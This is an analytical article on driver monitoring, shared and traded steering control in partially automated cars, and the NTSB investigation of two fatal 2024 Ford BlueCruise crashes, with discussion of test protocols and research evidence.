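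A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention. It estimates where the driver is looking from head and eye position, so it can detect a driver who has a hand on the wheel but is looking at a phone in their lap. Engineers distinguish "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. Lizard movements are harder to detect, and dark sunglasses or a long fringe can hide the eyes.

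### What the tests require in 2026

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets detailed targets for these cameras. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives 25 of its 30 points to driver monitoring. The system must be on at the start of every journey, and a single push of a button must not turn it off. To earn points for a given driver state, the car must detect it and respond:

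| Driver state | Main criterion |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short distraction | 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for at least 3 seconds |
| Unresponsive driver | No look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for at least 6 seconds |

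Repeated glances at a phone are a separate category, and the tests are harder when the phone is held near the driver's normal line of sight. At 20 km/h or more, the car must give a distracted driver a visual warning and either a sound or a vibration. If sunglasses or a cap stop the camera from working, the car must indicate this within ten seconds. Euro NCAP takes much of its evidence from a dossier supplied by the manufacturer, and a laboratory then spot-checks several driver states. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes tests of the warnings, the car's interventions and a system that has stopped working.

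These limits still let drivers look away a lot. A driver who takes four evenly spaced glances of 2.4 seconds in every 30 seconds stays below both distraction thresholds while looking away from the road 32% of the time. A warning after three seconds also comes too late for many sudden hazards, because a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres in that time. The camera can interrupt a long glance and perhaps discourage the habit, but a driver can still miss a hazard during any glance away from the road.

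Partly for this reason, the protocol also rewards cars that adjust their collision and lane support to the driver's state, which can mean stepping in earlier when the driver is distracted. A car with this support may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. This avoids nagging, but drivers who acknowledge the warning and stay distracted get no further reminders. Under Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the highest ratings require both continuous eye and head tracking and a link to the sensitivity of the assistance, so a torque sensor alone is not enough.

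Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) grades Level 2 systems separately. A car gets one score out of 100 for how well it assists and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The lower score counts, so a car that scores 50 for engagement cannot get more than 50 overall, however well it steers. Of the 100 engagement points, 20 are for detecting distraction and 5 for checking hands on the wheel. Only 2.5 are for a sound or vibration when the level of assistance drops, which seems low given how easily drivers in de Winter's study missed a silent switch-off.

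In the United States, IIHS rates driver monitoring too. Motor1's *IIHS*, an article about the two field studies, reports that nearly all of 14 carmakers received poor ratings. Alexandra Mueller, lead author of the IIHS Tesla study, considers escalating alerts very effective at changing behaviour, but says better safeguards must ensure that the change leads to more attentive driving.

### Looking at the road and understanding it

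Even a perfect camera would measure only where a driver looks. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene, and being able to control the car. These develop at different rates, so the first touch of the wheel or brake is an incomplete measure of readiness. The paper is a review and research agenda, with no new experiment measuring the gaps between them.

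Feng gives the example of a car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and prompts the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood which lane is closed, or may only be responding to the prompt. A prompted glance is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than an unprompted one. The same problem affects any alert that stops when the driver's eyes return to the road.

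A car could test whether the driver understands the situation by asking which lane is open. A correct answer would be better evidence of understanding than a glance, though it would not show that the driver could steer into that lane in time. Answering also takes attention and time that the driver may need for the manoeuvre. Conversation can make drivers feel less sleepy and look more engaged, according to a test-track study that Feng cites, but the reported analysis does not show whether they take over any better.

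## Steering together: shared control of one wheel

The main argument for shared control is that a driver who never fully hands over the steering has less to take back when the assistant makes a mistake. Drivers can share control of one part of the task and trade control of another. For example, someone who combines lane-keeping assistance with adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering but trades control of the speed.

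### Adding forces or blending commands

*Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect shared control. In direct shared control, the driver and the assistant both apply torque (turning force) to one steering wheel, whose angle still determines where the front wheels point. Researchers usually call this haptic shared control, because the driver can feel the assistant's torque. In indirect shared control, a computer mixes the driver's steering command with its own and sends the result to the front wheels. This suits steer-by-wire cars, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels.

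The simplest mixture is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_driver + α·u_assistant

Here u is the steering angle the car receives, and α is the assistant's authority, from 0 (only the driver steers) to 1 (only the assistant steers). Let α be 0.6. The driver sees a cyclist on the right and steers 2 degrees left (−2), but the assistant has misread a lane marking and steers 3 degrees right (+3). Then u = 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = +1, so the car turns 1 degree right, towards the cyclist. To make the car steer 2 degrees left, the driver would have to steer 9.5 degrees left.

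With α at 0.9, the driver would have to command −47 degrees. A large correction is also risky. If the assistant's authority drops to zero while the driver is still commanding −9.5 degrees, the car suddenly turns nearly five times as sharply as the driver wanted.

When the driver and the assistant both apply torque to one wheel, a driver who opposes the assistant must push harder but doesn't have to turn the wheel further. Suppose the assistant pulls the wheel towards its target angle with 0.5 newton metres (Nm) per degree of difference. To hold the wheel at −2° when the target is +3°, the driver must push against 2.5 Nm, ignoring tyre forces. The car then goes where the wheel points. If the driver relaxes, the wheel turns to +3°.

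The driver feels this pull before the car has moved far, and can tell that the assistant has a different plan. With the blend, the steering wheel turns to −2 as easily as usual, and the driver learns of the disagreement only from the car's path. Even then the cause is unclear, because a gust or a sloping road could have a similar effect.

Either method can also produce a bad result from two good plans. If the driver steers to pass an obstacle on the left and the assistant steers to pass it on the right, an equal blend sends the car straight into it. Equal and opposite torques on one wheel also cancel out, although the driver can feel the assistant's torque opposing theirs.

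### Setting authority and measuring conflict

Authority can stay fixed or change during a drive. In one rule that Wang and colleagues review, the driver steers alone while behaving safely, the controller takes over when the driver behaves dangerously, and the two share control in between. Other designs adjust authority smoothly in response to signs of drowsiness or distraction. Another follows a U-shaped curve, giving the most help to drivers who are doing either very little or a great deal. Some researchers instead treat the driver and the assistant as players in a game. In a non-cooperative game, each may steer to cancel out the other's input, while in a cooperative game, each takes account of the other's target path.

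*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* reports that measures of safety and the driver's state and effort strongly influence how systems calculate authority. It also finds that controllers with a built-in model of the driver cause less conflict at the wheel. *A novel trust based shared steering control for automated vehicle* describes a controller that calculates a level of trust in the driver after a tyre bursts, because a panicking driver may steer wrongly. Its designers tested it in computer simulations.

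These rules guard against the driver's errors but can make the assistant's errors worse. If the assistant has not detected the cyclist, it may classify the driver's swerve to the left as dangerous and raise its own authority, perhaps from 0.6 to 0.9, just when the driver most needs to overrule it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can fail when the system misjudges the situation or the driver's intention.

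Researchers measure conflict by comparing the driver's torque on the wheel with the assistant's. The torques are consistent if they turn the wheel the same way. If they oppose each other and the assistant's is stronger, the driver is only resisting, which slows the assistant's turn. A driver whose torque is stronger contradicts the assistant and turns the wheel the other way.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measure conflict between driver and assistant with a single number. They multiply the two torques when these oppose each other and exceed 0.2 Nm, then average the result over the drive. In the cyclist example, the product is 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. One second of this conflict counts as much as 25 seconds in which each side pushes with 0.5 Nm, so the average can't distinguish a brief emergency from a long, mild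 disagreement. Low conflict also doesn't prove that the drive was safe, because a driver who lets the assistant steer into the cyclist produces no conflict.

### The debate over sharing and trading

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out six pitfalls of automation and argued over whether shared control avoids them. They had debated the subject in front of students for ten years. Abbink defended shared control, de Winter defended traded control, and Petermeijer looked for common ground. The debate concerned haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's forces on the steering wheel, not systems that blend the driver's and automation's inputs without the driver feeling it.

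| Pitfall | Abbink's case for sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the road or of what the car is doing | Constant forces keep the driver informed | Forces can be too weak to feel, so drivers may not know whether the system is on |
| Losing manual skill | The driver keeps steering | Physical guidance can hinder learning |
| Too little work, then suddenly too much | The driver always has something to do | Current systems still need status lights and hands-on warnings, which add work |
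| Taking more risks because the system helps | This still happens, but good design can deal with it | Drivers went faster with guidance |
| Misuse | The driver feels the system's limits | Serious crashes linked to automation are rare and have other causes too |
| Disuse | Continuous guidance avoids abrupt alerts and switch-offs | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who may turn the system off |

Abbink's central argument is that drivers should stay physically involved as long as they are responsible for catching the car's failures. Traded control works in aircraft because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually more time to react. He would accept traded control in cars once it is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on.

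His most striking evidence comes from the experiment by Flemisch and colleagues. After the automation failed, every driver in one half of the experiment left the road, but the drivers using haptic shared control in the other half stayed in their lane. They were already holding the wheel and could feel the guidance disappear.

Shared steering would not help in the same way when the automation fails to brake for a stopped truck. Abbink's laboratory has developed an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot as the car gets too close to the one ahead. He reports that it helps drivers respond more quickly to automation failures.

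De Winter replied that shared steering has little benefit when nothing goes wrong. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering manually and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with guidance (113 km/h, up from 106 km/h), but not when the guidance weakened above a set speed. De Winter argues that a machine can keep a car in the middle of the lane better on its own.

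He also used an emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, in which drivers had to avoid a pedestrian. He assumed that automatic steering works in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Based on the experiment's results, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if the car steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The faulty cases can account for at most 10 collisions under either level of guidance, so at least 45 of the 55 and 218 of the 228 happen when the automatic steering is correct but the driver does not steer well enough with it.

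De Winter adds that the car alone would still do better if it were wrong in 25% of emergencies, which would cause 250 collisions. His other figures imply that strong guidance would cause more than 250 only if drivers failed to avoid a crash in at least 86% of the faulty cases. That is possible if drivers can barely override the guidance, but then they hardly share control. For weak guidance, the threshold is only 32%.

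Abbink excluded emergency systems from the debate because they act when a human could not react in time and no driver relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accused him of protecting his claim by removing a counterexample. But Abbink and colleagues had already defined shared control in 2018 as covering tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone, so he did not invent the restriction for this argument. Emergency steering shows that keeping the driver involved can be harmful when there is no time to think, but not that drivers should hand over the steering for the rest of the journey.

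Petermeijer argued that the choice between traded and shared control depends on the complexity of the environment. Traded control suits simple environments, where the car can request a takeover early or bring itself to safety. Shared control suits moderately complex ones, where failures are harder to predict and the driver must correct them quickly. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to switch off. De Winter and colleagues describe this pattern as hypothetical, and expect traded control to suit more environments as automation improves.

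Complexity in this sense depends on the system as well as the road. Even a simple-looking motorway with clear markings is hard for a car that can't detect stationary vehicles, because the car won't warn the driver about one. How much warning the car can give is a better guide to the choice than how busy the road looks.

Petermeijer also doubted that holding the wheel keeps a driver mentally involved. He wrote that there is little evidence for this, and that someone who uses shared control for a long time might keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

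### When the guidance is wrong

Petermeijer and colleagues compared shared and traded control on a test track, using the same steering algorithm for both. The algorithm guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. Drivers using shared control could correct the path with the automation still on, but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control, although both kinds of interruption may be annoying.

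Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, studied errors by both the driver and the assistant. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles on its centreline. Each obstacle came into view about four seconds before the vehicle would hit it. In every run, the driver could not see two obstacles chosen at random, and the automation could not detect another two. The participants knew that such obstacles existed.

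The researchers compared three ways of combining the driver and the automation. In the first, the driver pressed a button to take over. In the second, the automation took over when it predicted a collision. In the third, both acted on the wheel, and drivers could tighten their grip to overrule the automation or relax it to let the automation steer. Each person drove in each condition three times.

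Sharing control reduced collisions with obstacles that either the driver or the automation had missed, compared with either one driving alone, but it occasionally caused collisions with obstacles that both could detect. The button did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and automatic intervention did worst when the driver could not see one. Haptic shared control had the best overall results.

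The automation in the experiment sometimes missed an obstacle, but the design included no false detections, which made the wheel's pull unusually easy to interpret. If the wheel pulled away from a centreline that looked clear, the driver had good reason to let it. On a real road, the same pull could come from a misread lane marking, and a driver who has learned to yield to unexplained pulls would follow it. Shared control needs testing with both missed and false detections, as collision warnings do.

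George and colleagues made the assistant steer towards a motorcycle without warning. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane rural road. The car stayed at 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering. Each person completed four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control, and the assistant steered towards a motorcycle in all eight. In the traded mode, drivers took full control by applying more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and the assistant gradually resumed steering after they had eased off for a second.

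With shared control, participants responded to the error much sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), used a lower peak force (by 0.57) and kept a slightly larger margin before a collision with the motorcycle (by 0.35). Average conflict between the torques did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected shared control to reduce it.

Part of the faster response may have been physical. A driver who holds the wheel firmly resists the assistant's turn as soon as it starts, even before noticing the motorcycle, and the study could count this as a response. The resistance would still help protect the motorcyclist, but it is not evidence that shared control made drivers more alert. The participants also knew that the system might cause collisions, and it steered toward one in every drive.

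Participants' ratings after each drive did not reliably show how well they had coped. As the researchers had predicted, participants gave the car lower ratings for understanding the driver after drives with more conflict. But contrary to the prediction, they felt more in control in drives where they had responded more slowly. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary because the participants were similar in age and background and neither control mode was state of the art.

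Control can also be shared temporarily, to ease the driver back into driving. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested such a handover with 32 drivers in a simulator. The shared handover improved safety on average, especially when the reason for it was unrelated to the traffic situation. When another vehicle braked suddenly, it widened the differences between drivers. The researchers attribute this mainly to some drivers finding it mentally demanding, and suggest training.

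Trust can reduce the benefit of keeping the driver involved. *Effects of trust in human-automation shared control* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2021) studied 24 people in a simulated Level 3 car that shared steering and speed control with the driver. It measured trust in the system's safety, efficiency and ease of control. All three were more closely related to where drivers looked than to their other behaviour. Drivers who looked away from the road for longer came closer to a collision, and this relationship was stronger among those with higher trust.

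Drivers who found the car easier to control also had slightly less conflict with it over braking. This could mean that their braking matched the car's more often, or that they let it brake without intervening. Yin and colleagues conclude that overtrust leads to unsafe behaviour. Their correlations can't establish this, because the researchers did not vary trust. To show overtrust, they would also need to compare each driver's trust with what the system could do.

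### Cars that let drivers adjust the steering

Some Level 2 cars on sale share steering with the driver more readily than others. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep helping while the driver moves the car within its lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car when the driver steered, at least when IIHS surveyed owners for *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). The survey covered 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems, about 315 per manufacturer.

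Most owners in every group, including Tesla and General Motors owners, thought their system stayed on while they steered. Only a small minority thought it switched off completely. The owners then watched videos filmed from the driver's position with the system on. In the first, the road was clear, and in the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been swerving in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

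Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel in the second situation, and 48% less likely in the third. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 9–61% and 22–67%. The groups did not differ significantly on the clear road. Owners of cooperative systems were also 26–36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the situation.

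These percentages are relative, and few people in any group planned to keep their hands off the wheel. When passing the swerving trailer, 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners said they would keep their hands off, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. The gap between the cooperative and non-cooperative groups was about five people in every 100.

The Ford and General Motors systems allow hands-free driving on some roads, while the Tesla and Nissan systems require hands on the wheel. Within each of these pairs, the cooperative system had the lower figure, so permission to drive hands-free does not explain the difference. But people who like to steer may buy different brands from people who do not. The researchers adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free, but this adjustment accounts for only part of such differences between buyers.

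In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time. This hesitation would be a habit rather than a deliberate choice, since most owners of the non-cooperative systems did not know that steering switched them off. The survey can't test this explanation because it showed people a video and recorded what they said they would do, not what they did on the road.

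The survey also defined cooperation broadly, counting a system as cooperative if it stayed on, however hard it resisted. Some drivers complain that such systems fight them, so some manufacturers make the resistance strong at first but reduce it quickly as the driver keeps turning. Mueller and colleagues would like cars to require drivers to steer regularly, not merely allow it. But only 13–18% of owners in each group preferred to be involved in steering, and drivers have little to adjust on a long, straight road.

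## Fatal crashes with partial automation engaged

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, at night in early 2024. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was steering and controlling the speed in both cases. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or swerved. Three people died, none of them in the Fords.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), reconstructs the last seconds before each crash using data from the cars' recorders.

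| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Gaze on the road in the last 5 seconds, according to the car | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Car's rating of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
| Automatic emergency braking | On, but not triggered | On, but not triggered |
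| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |

### San Antonio

The San Antonio driver was a 44-year-old man who had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was driving home to Houston at night, following directions on the car's centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway, probably with some of its lights on. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver, who died, had nearly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

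The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds before impact. The Ford alerted its driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, so he was looking elsewhere when the Honda came into view. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the screen for the other 4.0 seconds. (One passage of the NTSB report gives the road glances as 0.4 seconds in total, but the itemised figures add up to 1.0.) Even if he watched the road for all three seconds between the second alert and those last five seconds, he looked at it for only 4 of the 12 seconds that the Honda was in view.

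The second alert came early enough for the driver to stop. The car was travelling at about 120 km/h and was still some 270 metres from the Honda, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 80 metres. The alert presumably made him look back at the road, but he soon returned to the screen.

The San Antonio driver's later glances at the road were probably too short to show him that the Honda was not moving. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, in which people who saw brief clips of traffic missed 57% of obvious hazards when only 1% of clips contained one. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. The San Antonio driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later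 told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on a curve in a motorway work zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of it.

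The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. NTSB used a hospital blood sample taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol was 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another blood test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, so the result shows little about her state while driving.

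The car recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. A photograph from the driver-facing camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel and her left hand around a dark object that looks like a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment. Investigators never had the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

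She had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. She had a clear view of at least 524 feet on the curve. At 71 mph, that gave her about 2.8 seconds to notice the Elantra and start braking hard in time to stop. At the 45 mph speed limit, she would have had about 6.5 seconds.

She may have had even less time than that, because a Hyundai Genesis in front of her may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them shortly before the crash. The recorder kept only two seconds of data before impact, too little to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The NTSB still concludes that the driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. That is convincing for the case its analysis describes, a sober driver at 45 mph, but much less certain for anyone at 71 mph.

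### What the cars could not detect

Three systems could have reacted to the stopped vehicles. One was adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed while BlueCruise is on. Ford designed it not to slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Both cars were travelling faster than that, so it was not going to react. Ford told NTSB that at long range the sensors too easily mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stationary vehicles, and that braking unnecessarily would endanger the traffic behind.

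The owner's manual did not say that, at motorway speed, the car would not slow down for stationary traffic. It did warn that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and that detection could be poor at night when a vehicle had no tail lights.

Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off and was supposed to work up to the car's top speed. But it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In the Philadelphia crash, the combined data first showed a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The camera never identified a threat, although its image from one second before impact shows the Elantra and what appears to be a person next to it. By the time the combined data showed the Elantra, braking could have slowed the car by only about 6 mph.

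The forward collision warning has a lower threshold, but its request came in the last 0.2 seconds, and the recorder does not show whether the car sounded the warning. In San Antonio, the module that stores most of this information recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power, though police video shows the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards.

These failures to brake resulted from the trade-off between false alarms and misses described earlier. They were not malfunctions, because Ford would not expect current radar and camera systems to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark. Ford chose a high threshold for braking and designed cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speed. That may be a reasonable choice for a car with an attentive driver, but it leaves the driver as the only safeguard in a situation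 that rarely occurs.

Safety ratings did not reveal the gap either. The Mach-E did well in all the tests with a stopped vehicle, but when Ford built these cars, the US government ran those tests only up to 45 mph for warnings and 25 mph for automatic braking, IIHS up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP up to about 50 mph.

From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake to some extent at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked as early and as hard as the standard requires at 62 mph. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. However, the standard does not specify how much a car traveling above 62 mph must slow down, and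 the low injury risk at 39 mph does not extend to people standing on the road, as in Philadelphia.

### How both drivers passed as attentive

BlueCruise's driver-facing camera system issued an alert after a driver looked away from the road for five seconds, but looking back for at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away 96% of the time without an alert by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2. The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds before the crash, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

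The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's newer criteria, covered in the section on attention, a driver counts as distracted after looking away for 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It is unclear whether this rule would have produced another alert in time. If he watched the road for two seconds after the second alert, the count would have restarted and reached only about four seconds by the crash. Euro NCAP's limit of three to four seconds for a single long look away would have helped more reliably, because it would have triggered the second alert at least a second earlier.

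The system could also misjudge where the driver was looking. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen. Investigators tested this in a stationary Mach-E with a driver of similar height to the woman in Philadelphia. When he looked at a phone held upright or sideways above the wheel, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments.

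The test used one person in a parked car, and his position may not have matched hers exactly. It shows that the system would not have detected her using a phone, but not that she was using one. Either way, the system classified her as attentive with high confidence.

Ford's monitoring was nevertheless better than that of many earlier cars, which relied on torque sensors alone. BlueCruise also allowed cooperative steering, which IIHS associates with more engaged drivers, but shared steering does little for a driver who has let go of the wheel. NTSB notes that neither driver was using BlueCruise as intended.

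### Were the drivers relying too much?

According to NTSB, the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was impairment by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, that again stemmed from overreliance. Speeding and Ford's failure to link its speed-limiting system properly to BlueCruise contributed. NTSB included the monitoring flaws in its findings but not in either statement of probable cause.

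NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Both drivers clearly overrelied by this definition, as does anyone who reads a message while a Level 2 system is on. The phrase "stemming from" also implies that they looked away because they were counting on the car. Investigators inferred this motive from the drivers' conduct. Nobody had measured either driver's trust, and NTSB interviewed neither of them.

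The inference is fairly strong for the San Antonio crash. The driver knew the system well and twice looked away for five seconds or more at about 75 mph. Someone steering by hand would risk leaving the lane in that time, so he was probably letting the car steer. He also kept looking back at the screen after two alerts. But people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices.

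The evidence from the Philadelphia crash is much weaker, because alcohol alone could explain why the driver did not react. Crashes involving alcohol impairment accounted for 30–32% of US traffic deaths between 2020 and 2023, and partial automation presumably played no part in nearly all of them. The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode and that she was going no faster than 64 mph, which may mean that she had a poor idea of what the car was doing. Investigators could not establish how much she had used BlueCruise before.

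The timing also raises doubts about whether the automation made her inattentive. Her car entered hands-free mode only 86 seconds before the crash. In the ten seconds before she first engaged BlueCruise, three readings show her eyes off the road while she was driving at about 77 mph with the system off or on standby. She may have been looking for the button, but the readings also fit a driver who was inattentive that night whether or not the car was steering.

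In its press release, NTSB (2026) said that overreliance contributed to both crashes, but it was less certain in the full report. There, it said that the Philadelphia driver's disengagement was likely due to phone use and overreliance, and listed that disengagement as one of several factors that may have interacted. A better test of overreliance would compare how often the same driver looks away with the system on and off, on similar roads. Ford's detailed gaze recorder could not provide that comparison because it worked only while BlueCruise was engaged.

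Some drivers override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator or steering, and a crash after an override would be poor evidence of reliance on the system. The recorder data rule out this explanation for the Philadelphia crash, since they show no override before impact.

### Safety features left unused

The Philadelphia driver may have relied too much on one assistant and too little on another, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the cruising speed. Drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which allows 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Ford was doing 71–72 mph, so NTSB infers that the speed assistant was off. This assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph with the assistant on.

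If the feature was off, this was underreliance with potentially fatal consequences. The NTSB concludes that at 45 mph the collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash, because the car had done well in tests at such speeds. But switching the assistant on would not have been enough without a stricter setting, because it could have allowed speeds up to 65 mph. At that speed, the driver would have had about 3.4 seconds to notice the Elantra and brake, compared with 2.8 seconds at her actual speed.

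Ford also let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was on, although the braking came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver had switched it off. A driver who does so because of false braking loses its protection when they are most likely to be looking elsewhere. The automatic emergency call after a crash was off by default. The San Antonio car made no such call, so its owner had probably never enabled it.

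These examples show how disuse can cause harm, but not how often. Crash investigations are a biased source for estimating this because they select cases in which something went wrong. If automatic braking prevents a collision, there is no fatal crash to investigate, and nobody counts the collisions it would have prevented in cars where it was off.

### Earlier crashes and unheeded advice

The NTSB had already investigated four crashes of Tesla cars with partial automation engaged. The first fatal one was in 2016, when a car hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. In 2018 one car hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, and another hit a crash barrier in Mountain View, California, while its driver was playing a game on his phone. In 2019 a car hit an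 articulated lorry in Delray Beach, Florida.

In each case, the probable cause included inattention that stemmed from overreliance. The same doubt about motive applies, although the Mountain View driver's game is clearer evidence of deliberate inattention than anything recorded in Philadelphia. The pattern recurred across two manufacturers with different kinds of monitoring, which makes it harder to blame one design or a few unusual drivers. But investigators chose which crashes to study, so these cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

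After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked US regulators to define what data automated cars should record and asked manufacturers for better ways to detect driver engagement than measuring force on the steering wheel. After the Mountain View crash, it asked for performance standards for driver monitoring. By 2026 the United States still had neither a recording requirement for partial automation nor a monitoring standard. Regulators had planned to consider adding automation data to crash recorders, but dropped this from their agenda in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

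The 2026 investigation produced six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can do.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) should require cars to notify their makers of serious crashes, to record what the automation was doing, and to monitor drivers in ways that catch repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight. These are three separate recommendations.
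- Ford should correct the same monitoring flaws, and should keep automatic braking on and limit speeding more tightly whenever BlueCruise is in use.

NTSB also repeated an earlier call for cars that can detect an intoxicated driver. Congress had set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on this, but NHTSA did not expect to finish analysing public comments until November 2026.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to comply with its recommendations. In letters dated 14 April, NTSB (2026) asked the two agencies and Ford to reply within 90 days. The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so even full compliance might not change the monitoring in cars already on the road. During the investigation, Ford defended its caution about false braking as consistent with the rest of the industry.

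### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A fatal crash shows how a system can fail, but not whether it does more harm than good. Researchers have found that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. It is less clear that continuous steering adds any benefit. The main evidence NTSB cites is *Convenience or Safety System?*, a 2024 IIHS study by Cicchino that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study found no reduction in crash rates from partial automation and concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature.

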